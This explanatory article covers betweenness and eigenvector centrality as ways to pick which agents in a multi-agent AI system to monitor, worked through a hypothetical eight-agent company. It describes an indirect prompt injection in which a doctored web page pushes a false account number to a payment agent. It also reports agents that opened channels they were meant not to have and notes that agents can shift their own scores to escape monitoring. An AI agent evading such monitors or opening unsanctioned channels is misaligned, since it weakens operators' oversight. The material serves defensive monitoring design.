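# Betweenness and eigenvector centrality as measures of which AI agents control information flow

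## Networks of AI agents and the argument for watching the central ones

Betweenness centrality and eigenvector centrality measure how important a position in a network is. Both come from social network analysis, the study of groups through the ties between their members. Betweenness reflects how often a member lies on the shortest routes between other members, while eigenvector centrality is high for members whose neighbours also score highly. Designers of systems in which many AI programs exchange messages have begun using centrality measures like these to choose which programs to inspect for errors and attacks. The reasoning is that a central program can spread a mistake further than one at the edge of the network, so limited inspection effort should go first to the central programs.

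An agent is a program, built on an AI model (usually a large language model), that receives messages, acts, and sends messages to others. Its actions may include searching the web, running code or paying a bill. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) defines a multi-agent system as several autonomous agents that make decisions, maintain private state and interact through communication channels or shared environments. Agents that share an environment can influence one another without sending a message. One common reason for building such systems is that an agent can hold only a limited amount of text in view, so several agents working in parallel cover more material than one (Anthropic, *How we built our multi-agent research system*).

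### Common layouts

In a chain, each agent receives the output of the agent before it. *ST-EVO* (2026) classifies MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems that write software, as chains. A ring is a chain in which the last agent's output returns to the first. In the ring that *Corrupting Ties* (2026) describes, five agents answer a question in turn, each seeing only its predecessor's decision and justification. The first agent then receives the fifth's output, revises its own answer and delivers the final one. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) gives round-robin debate among models as the typical use of a ring.

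In a hub, or star, layout, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which have no direct channels between them. Anthropic's research tool works this way. A lead agent plans the research, creates subagents that search different aspects of the question at the same time, and compiles their findings. *InconLens* (2026) describes centralised systems of this kind as among the most widely used.

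In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a hierarchy of agents at Cursor, a coding-tool company, that wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in close to a week. Planners explored the code and created tasks, sometimes launching sub-planners for particular areas. Workers carried out the tasks, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Fortune (2026) likened the result to a software team of hundreds of agents.

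In a mesh, agents talk as peers with no coordinator. Small meshes are common in debates between copies of one model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which announces a solution to a famous problem about fluid motion, describes a far larger system that comes close to a mesh. OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate with one another, and the group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once.

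Papers differ in how they name network layouts. *Corrupting Ties* reserves "fully connected" for a network in which every agent hears every other, and uses "mesh" for one in which each of five agents hears from three others. The same software can also be linked to different layouts. *ST-EVO* lists the AutoGen framework as an example of a star, while Li and colleagues cite its nested chats as a hierarchy.

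An operator can learn more from a measure of position in some network layouts than in others. In a ring or a complete mesh, all agents occupy equivalent positions, so any score based only on the links is the same for every agent. In a hub layout, the central agent is obvious without calculation. Centrality is most useful in irregular networks, where a few intermediaries connect several groups and the important positions are harder to spot by eye.

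### Describing a network as a graph

A hypothetical company runs eight agents. Four research agents, A, B, C and D, gather information about suppliers, and each is linked to the other three. D is also linked to E, a relay that forwards requests. E is linked to F, an execution manager, and F is linked to G, which pays invoices, and H, which sends e-mail.

A graph is a set of nodes and the links between them. Here the nodes are agents and the links are channels. The links in this company are undirected, meaning either end can send to the other. Many real channels run only one way, which a directed graph records. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) uses directed links to represent visibility, so a link from one agent to another means that the second can see the first's output. A link may also have a weight, such as the number of messages sent along it in a day.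 The company's links are unweighted, so each counts as one.

A path is a sequence of links that leads from one agent to another without visiting any agent twice, and its length is the number of links in it. The path A–D–E–F–G has length four, and the detour A–B–D–E–F–G has length five. A shortest path between two agents is one with the fewest links. Some pairs have more than one shortest path. For example, in a ring of four agents with undirected links, opposite agents have two, one each way around the ring.

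The adjacency matrix records the network's links in a square table. The entry in row *i* and column *j*, written *a<sub>ij</sub>*, is 1 if agents *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise. An agent's degree is its number of links, which equals the sum of its row.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
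| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every link has two ends, so the degrees add up to 20, twice the number of links, and the matrix is symmetric about its diagonal. The matrix of a directed graph need not be symmetric, and each agent has an in-degree, the number of incoming links, and an out-degree, the number of outgoing links. Papers differ on how to lay out the matrix. *Topology Matters* (2025) puts senders in the rows and receivers in the columns, whereas Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, do the reverse. A row sum is therefore an out-degree in the first paper and an in-degree in the second, so anyone who computes centrality from a published matrix has to check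 which convention it uses.

Degree, the number of links an agent has, is the simplest measure of position, but it understates E's importance in the company. E has only two links, fewer than any research agent, so an operator who ranked the eight agents by degree would put E sixth. Yet everything the research agents send towards the invoice and e-mail agents has to pass through E.

### The declared, recorded and actual graphs

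The same deployment can yield three different graphs. The declared graph consists of the channels that the operator designed or permitted. Li and colleagues point out that it is available before the system runs, because it is in the configuration, but that it specifies only which communications are possible. Agents may use only a small fraction of these channels. A group of 10,000 agents, all free to write to one another, has almost 100 million possible one-way channels. OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages in the work on the Navier–Stokes problem. If each message had a single recipient, at most about 3% of those channels carried a message.

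The recorded graph consists of the channels that appear in the operator's logs. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical deployment of 45 agents in which a central monitoring platform turns the logs into a graph of how often agents route work to each other, then flags agents with high betweenness as bottlenecks. The platform does this to find customer requests that bounce between departments. An operator could use the same calculation to look for places where a compromise could spread.

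The actual graph includes every channel through which agents affect one another, logged or not. It usually differs from the declared graph because of shared storage. Anthropic recommends that subagents save certain results in an external system and pass the lead agent only a reference. This avoids losses in retelling, but the content no longer passes through the hub. At Cursor, workers did not coordinate with each other, yet hundreds of them pushed changes to the same branch, where one worker's edit becomes part of what another builds on. Agents may also open channels that nobody intended. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were meant to work in isolation and their declared graph had no links.

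Shared storage also complicates how the graph is drawn. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists a shared message pool as a separate communication structure, alongside layered, centralised and decentralised ones. An analyst can represent the pool as an extra node linked to every agent that uses it, which makes it the most central point in the graph, or link every writer directly to every reader, which produces a mesh with no centre. Both representations are defensible, but they produce different centrality scores.

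### Compromise, criticality and exposure

An agent is compromised when it comes under an attacker's influence or misbehaves on its own. Zhou and colleagues distinguish agents that an attacker controls directly from "infected" agents, which were originally benign but now repeat or act on what a bad neighbour sent them. An infected agent can keep spreading the false content after the operator has cut off the original source.

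Li and colleagues also distinguish a channel's criticality from its exposure. Criticality is the harm that follows if bad content travels along the channel, and exposure is how easily a particular attacker can get bad content into it. Both ideas also apply to agents. In the eight-agent company, the research agents read web pages that any outsider can write, so their exposure is high. The channel from F to G has low direct exposure but high criticality, because a false instruction on it sends money to the wrong account. An attacker can reach that channel indirectly by doctoring a supplier page that A reads, so that a false account number travels through D, E and F to G, the agent that pays.

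Centrality scores contain no information about who can write to an agent or what the agent has permission to do. At best they approximate criticality, or how much harm trouble at that agent would cause. An operator who also wants to know where trouble is likely has to assess each agent's exposure using other knowledge of the system.

### Why operators do not check everything

Ranking the agents is necessary only because checking their messages takes computation. A typical monitor is a second language model that reads a message and judges whether it is false, malicious or out of place. Multi-agent systems already use a lot of computation before any monitoring is added. Anthropic reports that its own use about 15 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as ordinary chats do. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn in *MAS-Shield* that having a committee of models check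 every step often takes more computation than the task itself.

Checks also take time. Anthropic's lead agent waits for each set of subagents to finish before it proceeds, so a slow inspection of one subagent would hold up the whole system. Monitors also raise false alarms, which block legitimate work. A monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand would have raised about 2,700 false alarms across the 2.7 million messages of the Navier–Stokes effort, or about one every two minutes for 88 hours.

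The case for selective monitoring is weaker for small systems, and for checks that take less computation than a language model's judgement. An operator could plausibly inspect all ten links of the eight-agent company. Storing messages for later also takes far less computation than judging them on the spot. When an operator can inspect only a limited number or share of agents or channels, it needs a rule for choosing which ones. Ranking by centrality is one such rule. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes another from manufacturing, where engineers place a few sensors so that the readings together reveal which stage of production went wrong. This rule favours observations that complement each other, even if others score higher individually.

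### The argument in five premises

*ValueFlow* (2026) argues for ranking agents on the grounds that the measurements showing where an injected change has the most influence also identify the positions that "warrant prioritized monitoring". Wang and colleagues go further and build centrality scores into their defence. However, an operator has to accept five premises to conclude that an agent should be watched because it is central. Each can be partly true, in which case choosing agents by centrality might still be better than choosing at random, but much worse than a good choice.

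1. The recorded graph shows the channels that matter. If B can write to a file that F reads, B and F have a real link that the logs of messages omit, and E is no longer the only way across.

2. Information moves as the chosen measure assumes. A score based on shortest paths suits requests that take the most direct route. It suits a rumour less well, since A, B and C may repeat it to one another several times before D passes it on.

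3. A high score means more harm if the agent is compromised. G has a single link and the lowest degree in the company, yet it controls the payments. E's position looks commanding, but if E can only forward requests in a fixed format, it may have little room to alter them.

4. The scores survive errors and deliberate changes to the links. Logs have gaps, and an agent that can open a new channel can change its own score and those of others.

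5. Monitors belong on the highest scorers. D, E and F stand in a row, so monitors on all three would read many of the same requests three times over, while none would read what A, B and C tell one another. A monitor on F might also catch a false account number only after the research agents had already relied on it elsewhere.

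## Betweenness centrality: how often an agent lies between two others

An agent that passes messages between two others can delay them, alter them or drop them. Betweenness centrality measures how often an agent is in this position. *Centrality in Social Networks* (Freeman, 1978) traces the idea to Alex Bavelas, who suggested in 1948 that a person on the communication paths between others can influence a group by withholding or distorting information. Bavelas's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then ran experiments on whether a person's place in a network affected how the group worked.

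### Leavitt's experiments

In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, Leavitt (1949) divided 100 MIT undergraduates into 20 groups of five. Each group sat around a table with partitions between the members, who could communicate only by pushing written cards through slots. Each person held a card with five symbols on it, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards. Every group solved fifteen of these problems.

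Leavitt blocked some slots to create four layouts and ran five groups in each. In the wheel, four people could write only to a fifth in the middle. The chain was a line of five, and in the circle everyone could write to two neighbours. In the Y, two people could write only to a third. The third also had a channel to a fourth, who had a channel to the fifth.

Afterwards, Leavitt asked the participants whether their group had a leader and, if so, who it was. The table shows their answers alongside the betweenness scores Freeman later calculated for the same layouts. The highest possible score is 6.

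| Layout | Betweenness of the most central position | Participants, out of 25, who named that person leader |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 6 | 23 |
| Y | 5 | 17 |
| Chain | 4 | 12 |
| Circle | 1 (same for all) | No position named by more than 6 |

The central person in the wheel also sent nearly half of the group's messages, about 103 over the fifteen problems, while each of the others sent between 26 and 30. In one wheel group, this person mistook incoming information for answers and sent it on to the others as the solution. The group took a few problems to recover. Leavitt pointed out that a single mistake in the middle of a wheel tends to produce several more, because the people at the edge have good reason to accept what they receive. The circle groups made the most errors, an average of 16.6 each, but they corrected 61% of them, a larger share than in any other layout. Leavitt tentatively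 suggested that people with two sources of information check one against the other.

These results support the idea that position matters, but they do not single out betweenness as the measure that explains them. The person in the middle of a wheel has the highest betweenness, but also the most links and the shortest distances to everyone else, and Leavitt's own index of centrality used distances. The chain is evidence against degree, because its three inner people have two links each, yet 12 participants named the middle one as leader and only 6 named either of the other two. Distance and betweenness both fit that pattern. Later experiments gave less clear results, and Freeman quotes a 1968 review which concluded that the research had not produced "consistent and cumulative results".

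People in central positions also did not always use them. In some chain groups the middle person tried to avoid responsibility by handing all the information to a neighbour, and occasionally succeeded. In the Y, the fourth person had a betweenness of 3 but only passed information and answers between the third and fifth.

### Freeman's definition

Freeman published a formal measure of betweenness in 1977, and a mathematician named Anthonisse had independently developed one in 1971. In his 1978 article, Freeman separated three ideas that earlier writers had lumped together as centrality. Degree reflects how much communication a person may take part in. Closeness is high when a person is a short distance from everyone else, and it reflects independence from intermediaries. Betweenness reflects a "potential for control" over what others tell each other.

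The definition looks at every pair of agents *s* and *t* and asks what share of the shortest paths between them runs through a third agent *v*. Write *σ<sub>st</sub>* for the number of shortest paths between *s* and *t*, and *σ<sub>st</sub>*(*v*) for the number of those that pass through *v*. The betweenness of *v* is the sum of the shares:

*C<sub>B</sub>*(*v*) = Σ *σ<sub>st</sub>*(*v*) / *σ<sub>st</sub>*

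The sum runs over all pairs that do not include *v*, and counts each pair once.

In the eight-agent company, every pair has exactly one shortest path, so each share is 0 or 1 and the sum is the number of pairs whose shortest path passes through the agent.

- D lies between the three agents A, B and C on one side and the four agents E, F, G and H on the other, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs.
- E lies between A, B, C and D on one side and F, G and H on the other, which makes 4 × 3 = 12.
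- F lies between the five agents A to E and the two agents G and H, which makes 10. It also lies between G and H, for a total of 11.
- A, B and C score 0, because each of them has direct links to the other two and to D, so no shortest path needs to pass through them.
- G and H score 0, because each has only one link and no path can continue past it.

With eight agents, each can lie between at most 21 pairs, the number of pairs among the other seven. For *n* agents the maximum is (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2, and Freeman proved that only the centre of a star reaches it. Dividing by the maximum gives a normalised score between 0 and 1 that can be compared across networks of different sizes. D and E score 0.57 and F scores 0.52. E ties for first by betweenness, although it ranked sixth in the company by degree.

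The fractions in the formula matter when a pair has several equally short paths. Suppose the company adds a second relay next to E, also linked to D and F. Each of the 12 pairs that E used to separate now has two shortest paths, one through each relay, so E's score falls to 6 and the new relay also scores 6. Similarly, in LibreTexts' *Betweenness Centrality*, a professor who can send a request to the head of the university through two channels depends less on either one. Splitting the credit equally assumes that senders use both relays equally. If D still sends everything through E, E keeps all of its influence even though its score has halved.

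Freeman made a stronger statement in 1980, which White and Borgatti (1994) quote in *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs*. He wrote that someone who lies on all the shortest paths between two people "can distort or falsify any information passing through him". If E can only forward requests in a fixed format, it has little of that power, but its score is still 12.

### Directed, weighted and link-based versions

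In a directed graph, a path must follow the direction of the channels, so White and Borgatti treat *s* to *t* and *t* to *s* as separate cases and sum over ordered pairs. They halve the total so that a network in which every channel runs both ways gets the same scores as under Freeman's definition.

Suppose that the company's research agents still write freely to one another, but that requests beyond D travel only towards G and H, with no replies. D and E each lie between 12 ordered pairs. F lies between 10, because G and H can no longer reach each other. The maximum also changes, since some agents cannot send and so can never start a path. White and Borgatti give it as

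(*n<sub>I</sub>* − 1)(*n<sub>O</sub>* − 1) − (*n<sub>S</sub>* − 1)

ordered pairs, where *n<sub>I</sub>* is the number of agents with incoming channels, *n<sub>O</sub>* the number with outgoing channels and *n<sub>S</sub>* the number with both. Here these are 8, 6 and 6, so the maximum is 7 × 5 − 5 = 30, and D and E have normalised scores of 0.40.

In a directed graph, an agent that only sends messages or only receives them always has a betweenness of zero. This includes an agent that reads web pages and reports on them without taking instructions from other agents, even though it may be the easiest one for an attacker to reach.

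Weights allow for differences between channels. *Node centrality in weighted networks* (2010) warns that discarding them leaves a poorer description of the network. Brandes (2001), in *A Faster Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality*, defines the length of a path as the sum of the weights of its links, so the shortest path has the smallest total. This works well if the weights are costs or delays. If they are message counts, the busiest channel becomes the longest, and shortest paths tend to avoid it. An analyst can prevent this by using the reciprocal of each count as the weight, so that a channel with 500 messages a day has length 1/500.

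Weights also make exact ties rare. If the company's two relays take 100 and 101 milliseconds to forward a request, the faster one gets all the credit for the 12 pairs. Rounding the delays to the nearest ten milliseconds would restore the even split. When a ranking depends on differences this small, the operator should try several roundings before acting on it.

Link betweenness, which MathWorld calls edge betweenness, applies the same count to channels. A link's score is the number of pairs whose shortest path uses it, with the usual fractions for ties. Unlike an agent's score, it includes paths that start or end at the agents it connects, since a message from F to G travels along the channel between them.

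| Channel | Pairs whose shortest path uses it |
|---|---|
| D–E | 16 |
| E–F | 15 |
| F–G, F–H | 7 each |
| A–D, B–D, C–D | 5 each |
| A–B, A–C, B–C | 1 each |

This version suits an operator who inspects messages in transit rather than whole agents. It also gives some weight to the channel that carries payment instructions, but it gives the e-mail channel the same score.

### Brandes's algorithm

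Betweenness can be calculated directly from its definition by finding all the shortest paths, then checking every pair of agents for each possible intermediary. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of agents, and the storage with its square. Brandes reported in 2001 that this made comparisons impractical for networks of more than a few hundred members. Brandes's algorithm gives exactly the same scores without examining each pair separately.

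It handles one starting agent *s* at a time, in two passes.

1. Moving outwards from *s*, the program visits all the agents at distance one, then those at distance two, and so on. For each agent it records the distance from *s*, the number of shortest paths from *s*, and the predecessors, meaning the agents that come immediately before it on those paths.
2. Moving back from the most distant agents towards *s*, the program works out how much *s* depends on each agent to reach the others. This quantity, the dependency *δ<sub>s</sub>*(*v*), is the sum of the betweenness shares of *v* over all the destinations that *s* can reach.

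The second pass is fast because the dependency on an agent follows from the dependencies on the agents just beyond it:

*δ<sub>s</sub>*(*v*) = Σ (*σ<sub>sv</sub>* / *σ<sub>sw</sub>*) × (1 + *δ<sub>s</sub>*(*w*))

The sum covers every agent *w* that has *v* as a predecessor. The 1 accounts for *w* itself as a destination, and *δ<sub>s</sub>*(*w*) accounts for the agents that *s* reaches through *w*. The fraction is the share of the shortest paths from *s* to *w* that pass through *v*.

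Starting from A, the outward pass finds B, C and D at distance one, E at two, F at three, and G and H at four. On the way back, G and H have a dependency of 0. F gets 1 for G and 1 for H, a total of 2. E gets 1 + 2 = 3, and D gets 1 + 3 = 4. So A needs D to reach four agents, E to reach three and F to reach two. With the second relay in place, E would get half of 1 + 2, or 1.5, because half of A's shortest paths to F would use the other relay.

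The program repeats both passes from every agent and adds up the results.

| Starting agent | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| D | – | 3 | 2 |
| E | 3 | – | 2 |
| F | 3 | 4 | – |
| G | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| H | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 22 |

In an undirected graph, each pair appears twice, once from either end, so the totals must be halved, which gives 12, 12 and 11 again. The individual rows also show, for example, that G relies on F to reach all six remaining agents, so a compromised F could cut G off or control everything it receives.

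For *n* agents and *m* links, the running time is proportional to *n* × *m*, written O(*nm*), and the storage to *n* + *m*. Weighted graphs need O(*nm* + *n*² log *n*) time, because finding the nearest unvisited agent takes more work. Brandes tested the method on a network of 4,259 drug users with 61,693 directed, weighted links, and it took 448 seconds. The largest part of that network analysed before then had 494 people and took 25 minutes on a slower computer.

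Betweenness is therefore practical to compute for any current multi-agent system. If each of the 2.7 million messages in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort had used a different channel among 10,000 agents, the calculation would take on the order of 27 billion steps, which a modern computer can complete in minutes. *An Adaptive Version of Brandes' Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality* describes later speed-ups that come from processing agents with a single link, such as G and H, before the main calculation. *Faster Betweenness Centrality Updates in Evolving Networks* (2017) describes how to update the scores when agents open or close channels, as they often do during a task.

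### Cases where the score misleads

In a complete graph, all agents are directly linked to each other, so each scores zero. In an undirected ring of five, each agent scores 1 out of a possible 6. In a one-way ring of five, like the debate ring in *Corrupting Ties*, each agent lies between 6 of a possible 12 ordered pairs, because a message to a distant member has to pass through every agent in between. Betweenness can therefore help an operator compare these layouts, but the agents within any one of them all score the same, so the operator has to choose whom to watch by role instead.

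G is a more serious problem because it pays the invoices. If compromised, it could send money to a thief without another agent's help, yet its betweenness is zero because it lies between no two other agents. Some analysts count the ends of a path as part of it, which adds 7 to every agent's score in the company, one for each pair to which the agent belongs. G then has 7 and E has 19, which can make the problem less obvious but leaves the ranking unchanged. Betweenness measures control over other agents' communication, but an agent at the end of a line may do damage through its own actions. An operator who uses betweenness to allocate monitors also needs a separate list of agents with dangerous permissions.

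Small differences in path length can also have large effects on the score. Suppose the company connects D to F through two new agents in a row, bypassing E. The route through E has two links and the detour has three, so E keeps its full score of 12, although D can now reach F without E. If the company instead opens a direct channel between D and F, the route through E is no longer the shortest, and E's score drops from 12 to 0, although D can still send requests through it. In the first case the score overstates how much the others depend on E, and in the second it could lead an operator to stop watching an agent that still handles traffic.

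The scores of D, E and F also reflect their overlap, because all three include the six pairs that combine A, B or C with G or H.

### Dropping the shortest-path assumption

*Centrality and network flow* observes that measures that count only shortest paths appear to assume that whatever moves through the network follows only those paths. Two well-known variants of betweenness relax this assumption.

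Freeman, Borgatti and White (1991), in *Centrality in valued graphs*, treat the network as a system of pipes. Each link has a capacity, which might stand for how much two people talk, and the analyst calculates the most that could flow from *s* to *t* using all available routes at once. An agent's flow betweenness is the amount of this maximum flow that passes through it, summed over all pairs of other agents. In a five-person example from the paper, the maximum flows between the pairs that exclude one person, *b*, total 20 units. Of these, 5 must pass through *b*, so *b*'s normalised score is 0.25.

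Flow betweenness uses link strengths directly and counts routes longer than the shortest. It differs from ordinary betweenness in networks with loops, but the two match exactly when there are no loops and every link has a capacity of one, because only one route then connects any two members.

Several ways of routing flow through the pipes may achieve the same maximum, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing among them. The five-person example counts only the flow that must pass through *b*. *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* (Newman, 2005) instead describes flow betweenness as the most flow that could pass through an agent in any routing that achieves the maximum. In the eight-agent company, if every channel has a capacity of one, A scores 3 under the first rule and 11 under the second, which puts a research agent level with F. Anyone using flow betweenness to rank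 agents should check which rule the software follows.

Newman's main objection to flow betweenness is that it still assumes ideal routing, since information would have to take the routes that maximize total flow. The measure can also miss an intermediary whose route runs alongside a bottleneck. In one of Newman's test networks, two groups have several connections between them, but at most two units of flow can cross at once. One unit goes through each of two busy members. A third member with an equally short route gets a flow score of 0.004, while ordinary group members get 0.024.

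Newman's alternative, random-walk betweenness, models a message sent without any information about where its target is. At each step the message moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, with each neighbour equally likely, until it reaches the target. An agent's score is the net number of times such a message passes through it, averaged over all pairs. Newman cancels passages in opposite directions because a message that wanders back and forth through the same agent has made no progress. He found that the scores were mostly useless without this correction.

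The same scores come from an electrical circuit in which every link is an identical resistor. One unit of current enters at *s* and leaves at *t*, and an agent's score for that pair is the current flowing through it. More current takes the shorter routes, but some takes the longer ones. To calculate the scores, Newman starts with a matrix that has each agent's degree on the diagonal and −1 for each pair of linked agents. Removing one row and the matching column makes the matrix invertible, and the inverse gives the voltage at every agent for any *s* and *t*. The current along a link is the difference in voltage between its ends, and the current through an agent is half the total on its links.

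The table compares the measures on the company's original network. It counts each pair once, leaves out the ends of paths, and uses the stricter rule for flow.

| Agent | Shortest-path | Flow | Random-walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 15 | 12.75 |
| E | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| F | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| A, B, C (each) | 0 | 3 | 2.75 |
| G, H (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both variants break the tie between D and E, because D also carries some of what A, B and C tell one another. They also give the research agents some credit for repeating information within their group. G remains at zero, which Newman considers sensible for a member in a dead end. That is sensible for a measure of passing traffic, but it also means neither variant helps an operator find the agent that pays the invoices.

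Random-walk betweenness reduces the sudden jumps. When the company opens the direct channel between D and F, a third of the current between the two sides still flows through E, so E scores 4 instead of 0. With the two-agent detour, E carries 60% of the current for the 12 pairs it used to separate, so its credit for them falls from 12 to 7.2. Newman reports the same effect in a test network where two gateways join two groups directly and a go-between has links to both gateways. Shortest-path betweenness gives the go-between 0.200, the same as an ordinary group member, while the random-walk version gives it 0.333 and the ordinary member 0.269. Newman's figures include the ends of paths, so none of them is zero.

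The calculation takes O((*m* + *n*)*n*²) time, roughly *n* times as long as Brandes's algorithm. Newman found it practical for networks of up to about 10,000 members on the desktop computers of the day. His method also assumes that every link works in both directions. *Random Walk Fundamental Tensor and Its Applications to Network Analysis* (2018) extends the measure to directed networks, which are needed to describe many agent systems.

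Software agents seldom pass messages on at random, but they do not always find the shortest route either. Newman describes the two measures as opposite ends of a range, from information that takes the shortest route to its target to information that moves at random, and suggests calculating both. In the company, both measures give the same order for the top three agents apart from the tie, so an operator could use either. If E ranked high on one and low on the other, the operator would have to check the logs to see how requests actually travel before deciding whether to watch E.

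## Eigenvector centrality: being linked to well-linked agents

Betweenness treats every pair of agents alike, so a path that ends at a busy agent counts for no more than one that ends at an isolated agent. Eigenvector centrality instead gives an agent a high score if its neighbours have high scores, which depend in turn on their own neighbours. The sociologist Phillip Bonacich set out the measure in *Factoring and Weighting Approaches to Status Scores and Clique Identification* (1972), which showed that three very different ways of measuring popularity or centrality lead to essentially the same solution when ties run in both directions. *Spectral Ranking* (2009) credits Landau, Seeley and Berge with earlier versions, the first of which Landau devised in 1895 for chess tournaments.

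### Bonacich's definition

Write *x<sub>i</sub>* for the score of agent *i*. Bonacich's rule makes each score proportional to the sum of the neighbours' scores:

*λx<sub>i</sub>* = Σ *a<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*

The sum runs over all agents *j*, *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the entry in the adjacency matrix, and *λ* is the same constant for every agent. If *M* is the matrix and *x* is the list of scores, the rule becomes *Mx* = *λx*. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it, so *x* is an eigenvector of *M*, and *λ* is its eigenvalue. A matrix usually has several eigenvectors, and eigenvector centrality uses the leading one, which has the largest eigenvalue.

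For the eight-agent company, *λ* is about 3.10. Only the proportions between scores matter, so we can set the top score to 1. D then scores 1.00, A, B and C score 0.91 each, E scores 0.37, F scores 0.15, and G and H score 0.05 each. For example, the scores of E's neighbours, D and F, add up to 1.15, and dividing that by *λ* gives E's score of 0.37.

On a connected graph, only one set of positive scores satisfies the definition, apart from the choice of scale, even though the definition looks circular. *Localization and centrality in networks* (Martin, Zhang and Newman, 2014) cites the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices without negative entries, as the guarantee. To see why, first suppose no score is negative and one agent scores zero. Its neighbours' scores must then add up to zero, so each of them is zero too, and the zeros spread across the whole graph. Now suppose there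 are two positive solutions with the same *λ*. We can subtract a multiple of one from the other, just large enough to bring some agent to zero while leaving none negative. The remainder still satisfies the rule, so it must be zero everywhere, and the two solutions differ only in scale. On an undirected graph, two positive solutions cannot have different values of *λ* either, because eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are at right angles, and two lists of positive numbers never are.

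The guarantee fails if the graph is disconnected. If E went offline, the research agents would form one piece and F, G and H another. The leading eigenvector would give A, B, C and D equal scores and the other three zero, although F would still be passing instructions to the agent that pays invoices.

### Finding the scores by repeated multiplication

A program can find the scores by giving every agent a 1, then repeatedly replacing each score with the sum of the neighbours' scores. The table shows the results for the company, rescaled after each round so that D's score is 1.

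| Round | D | A, B, C (each) | E | F | G, H (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The first round gives each agent's degree. Each later round extends the count by one link, so before rescaling, an agent's score after *k* rounds is the number of *k*-link walks that start at that agent. A walk is a path that may visit the same agent more than once. The rescaled scores settle because each round multiplies each eigenvector's part of the list by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the rest. The number of walks eventually grows by a factor of about 3.10 per round. This factor is the largest eigenvalue, which also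 appears in models of contagion.

The method needs a small change for hub layouts. With one hub and four subagents, the ratio of the hub's score to a subagent's keeps alternating between 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. Including each agent's own current score in its sum stops the alternation without changing the eigenvector, and the ratio settles at 2 to 1.

### Why E and A change places

| Agent | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector |
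|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 12 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C (each) | 3 | 0 | 0.91 |
| E | 2 | 12 | 0.37 |
| F | 3 | 11 | 0.15 |
| G, H (each) | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

E ties for first on betweenness but comes fifth on eigenvector centrality, where A, with a betweenness of zero, ties for second. The rankings differ because eigenvector centrality depends on how many long walks start at each agent. A walk that starts at A can circulate among the four research agents indefinitely, with three choices of next step at A, B or C and four at D. A walk that starts at G has to go to F, where two of the three links lead to dead ends. As a result, the research agents hold 86% of the total score, and F has only a sixth of A's score despite having as many links.

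The two measures therefore suit different problems. If A misreads a supplier's web page and B, C and D repeat the mistake to one another, the false claim may gain support without passing through E. Eigenvector centrality reflects A's place in that group. If the operator is worried that someone will alter a payment request on its way to F, E matters more and betweenness is the better guide. Both measures rank G, which makes the payments, at or near the bottom.

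### Which direction of link should count

In a directed graph, an agent may receive from one set of agents and send to another, so the analyst has to decide which set makes the agent important. Bonacich and Lloyd (2001), in *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations*, give examples of both. A pupil becomes more popular when popular pupils choose them, and a member of a communication network becomes a better source by hearing from well-informed members. But in a hierarchy, people gain power by having power over other powerful people.

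A score based on incoming links helps an operator find where information collects. To find out how far trouble would spread from an agent, it helps to use outgoing links, so that an agent scores highly if it sends to agents that send to many others. If the software counts only incoming links, the operator can reverse every link before running it.

The choice between incoming and outgoing links matters in the one-way version of the company, where requests beyond D travel only towards G and H. With incoming links, the four research agents each score 1.00, E scores 0.33, F scores 0.11, and G and H each score 0.04. With outgoing links, the research agents still score 1.00, but the other four score zero. G and H send to no one, so F gains nothing from sending to them, and E gains nothing from sending to F. Outgoing scores should show how far a fault would spread, but here they give zero to the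 relay that handles every payment request.

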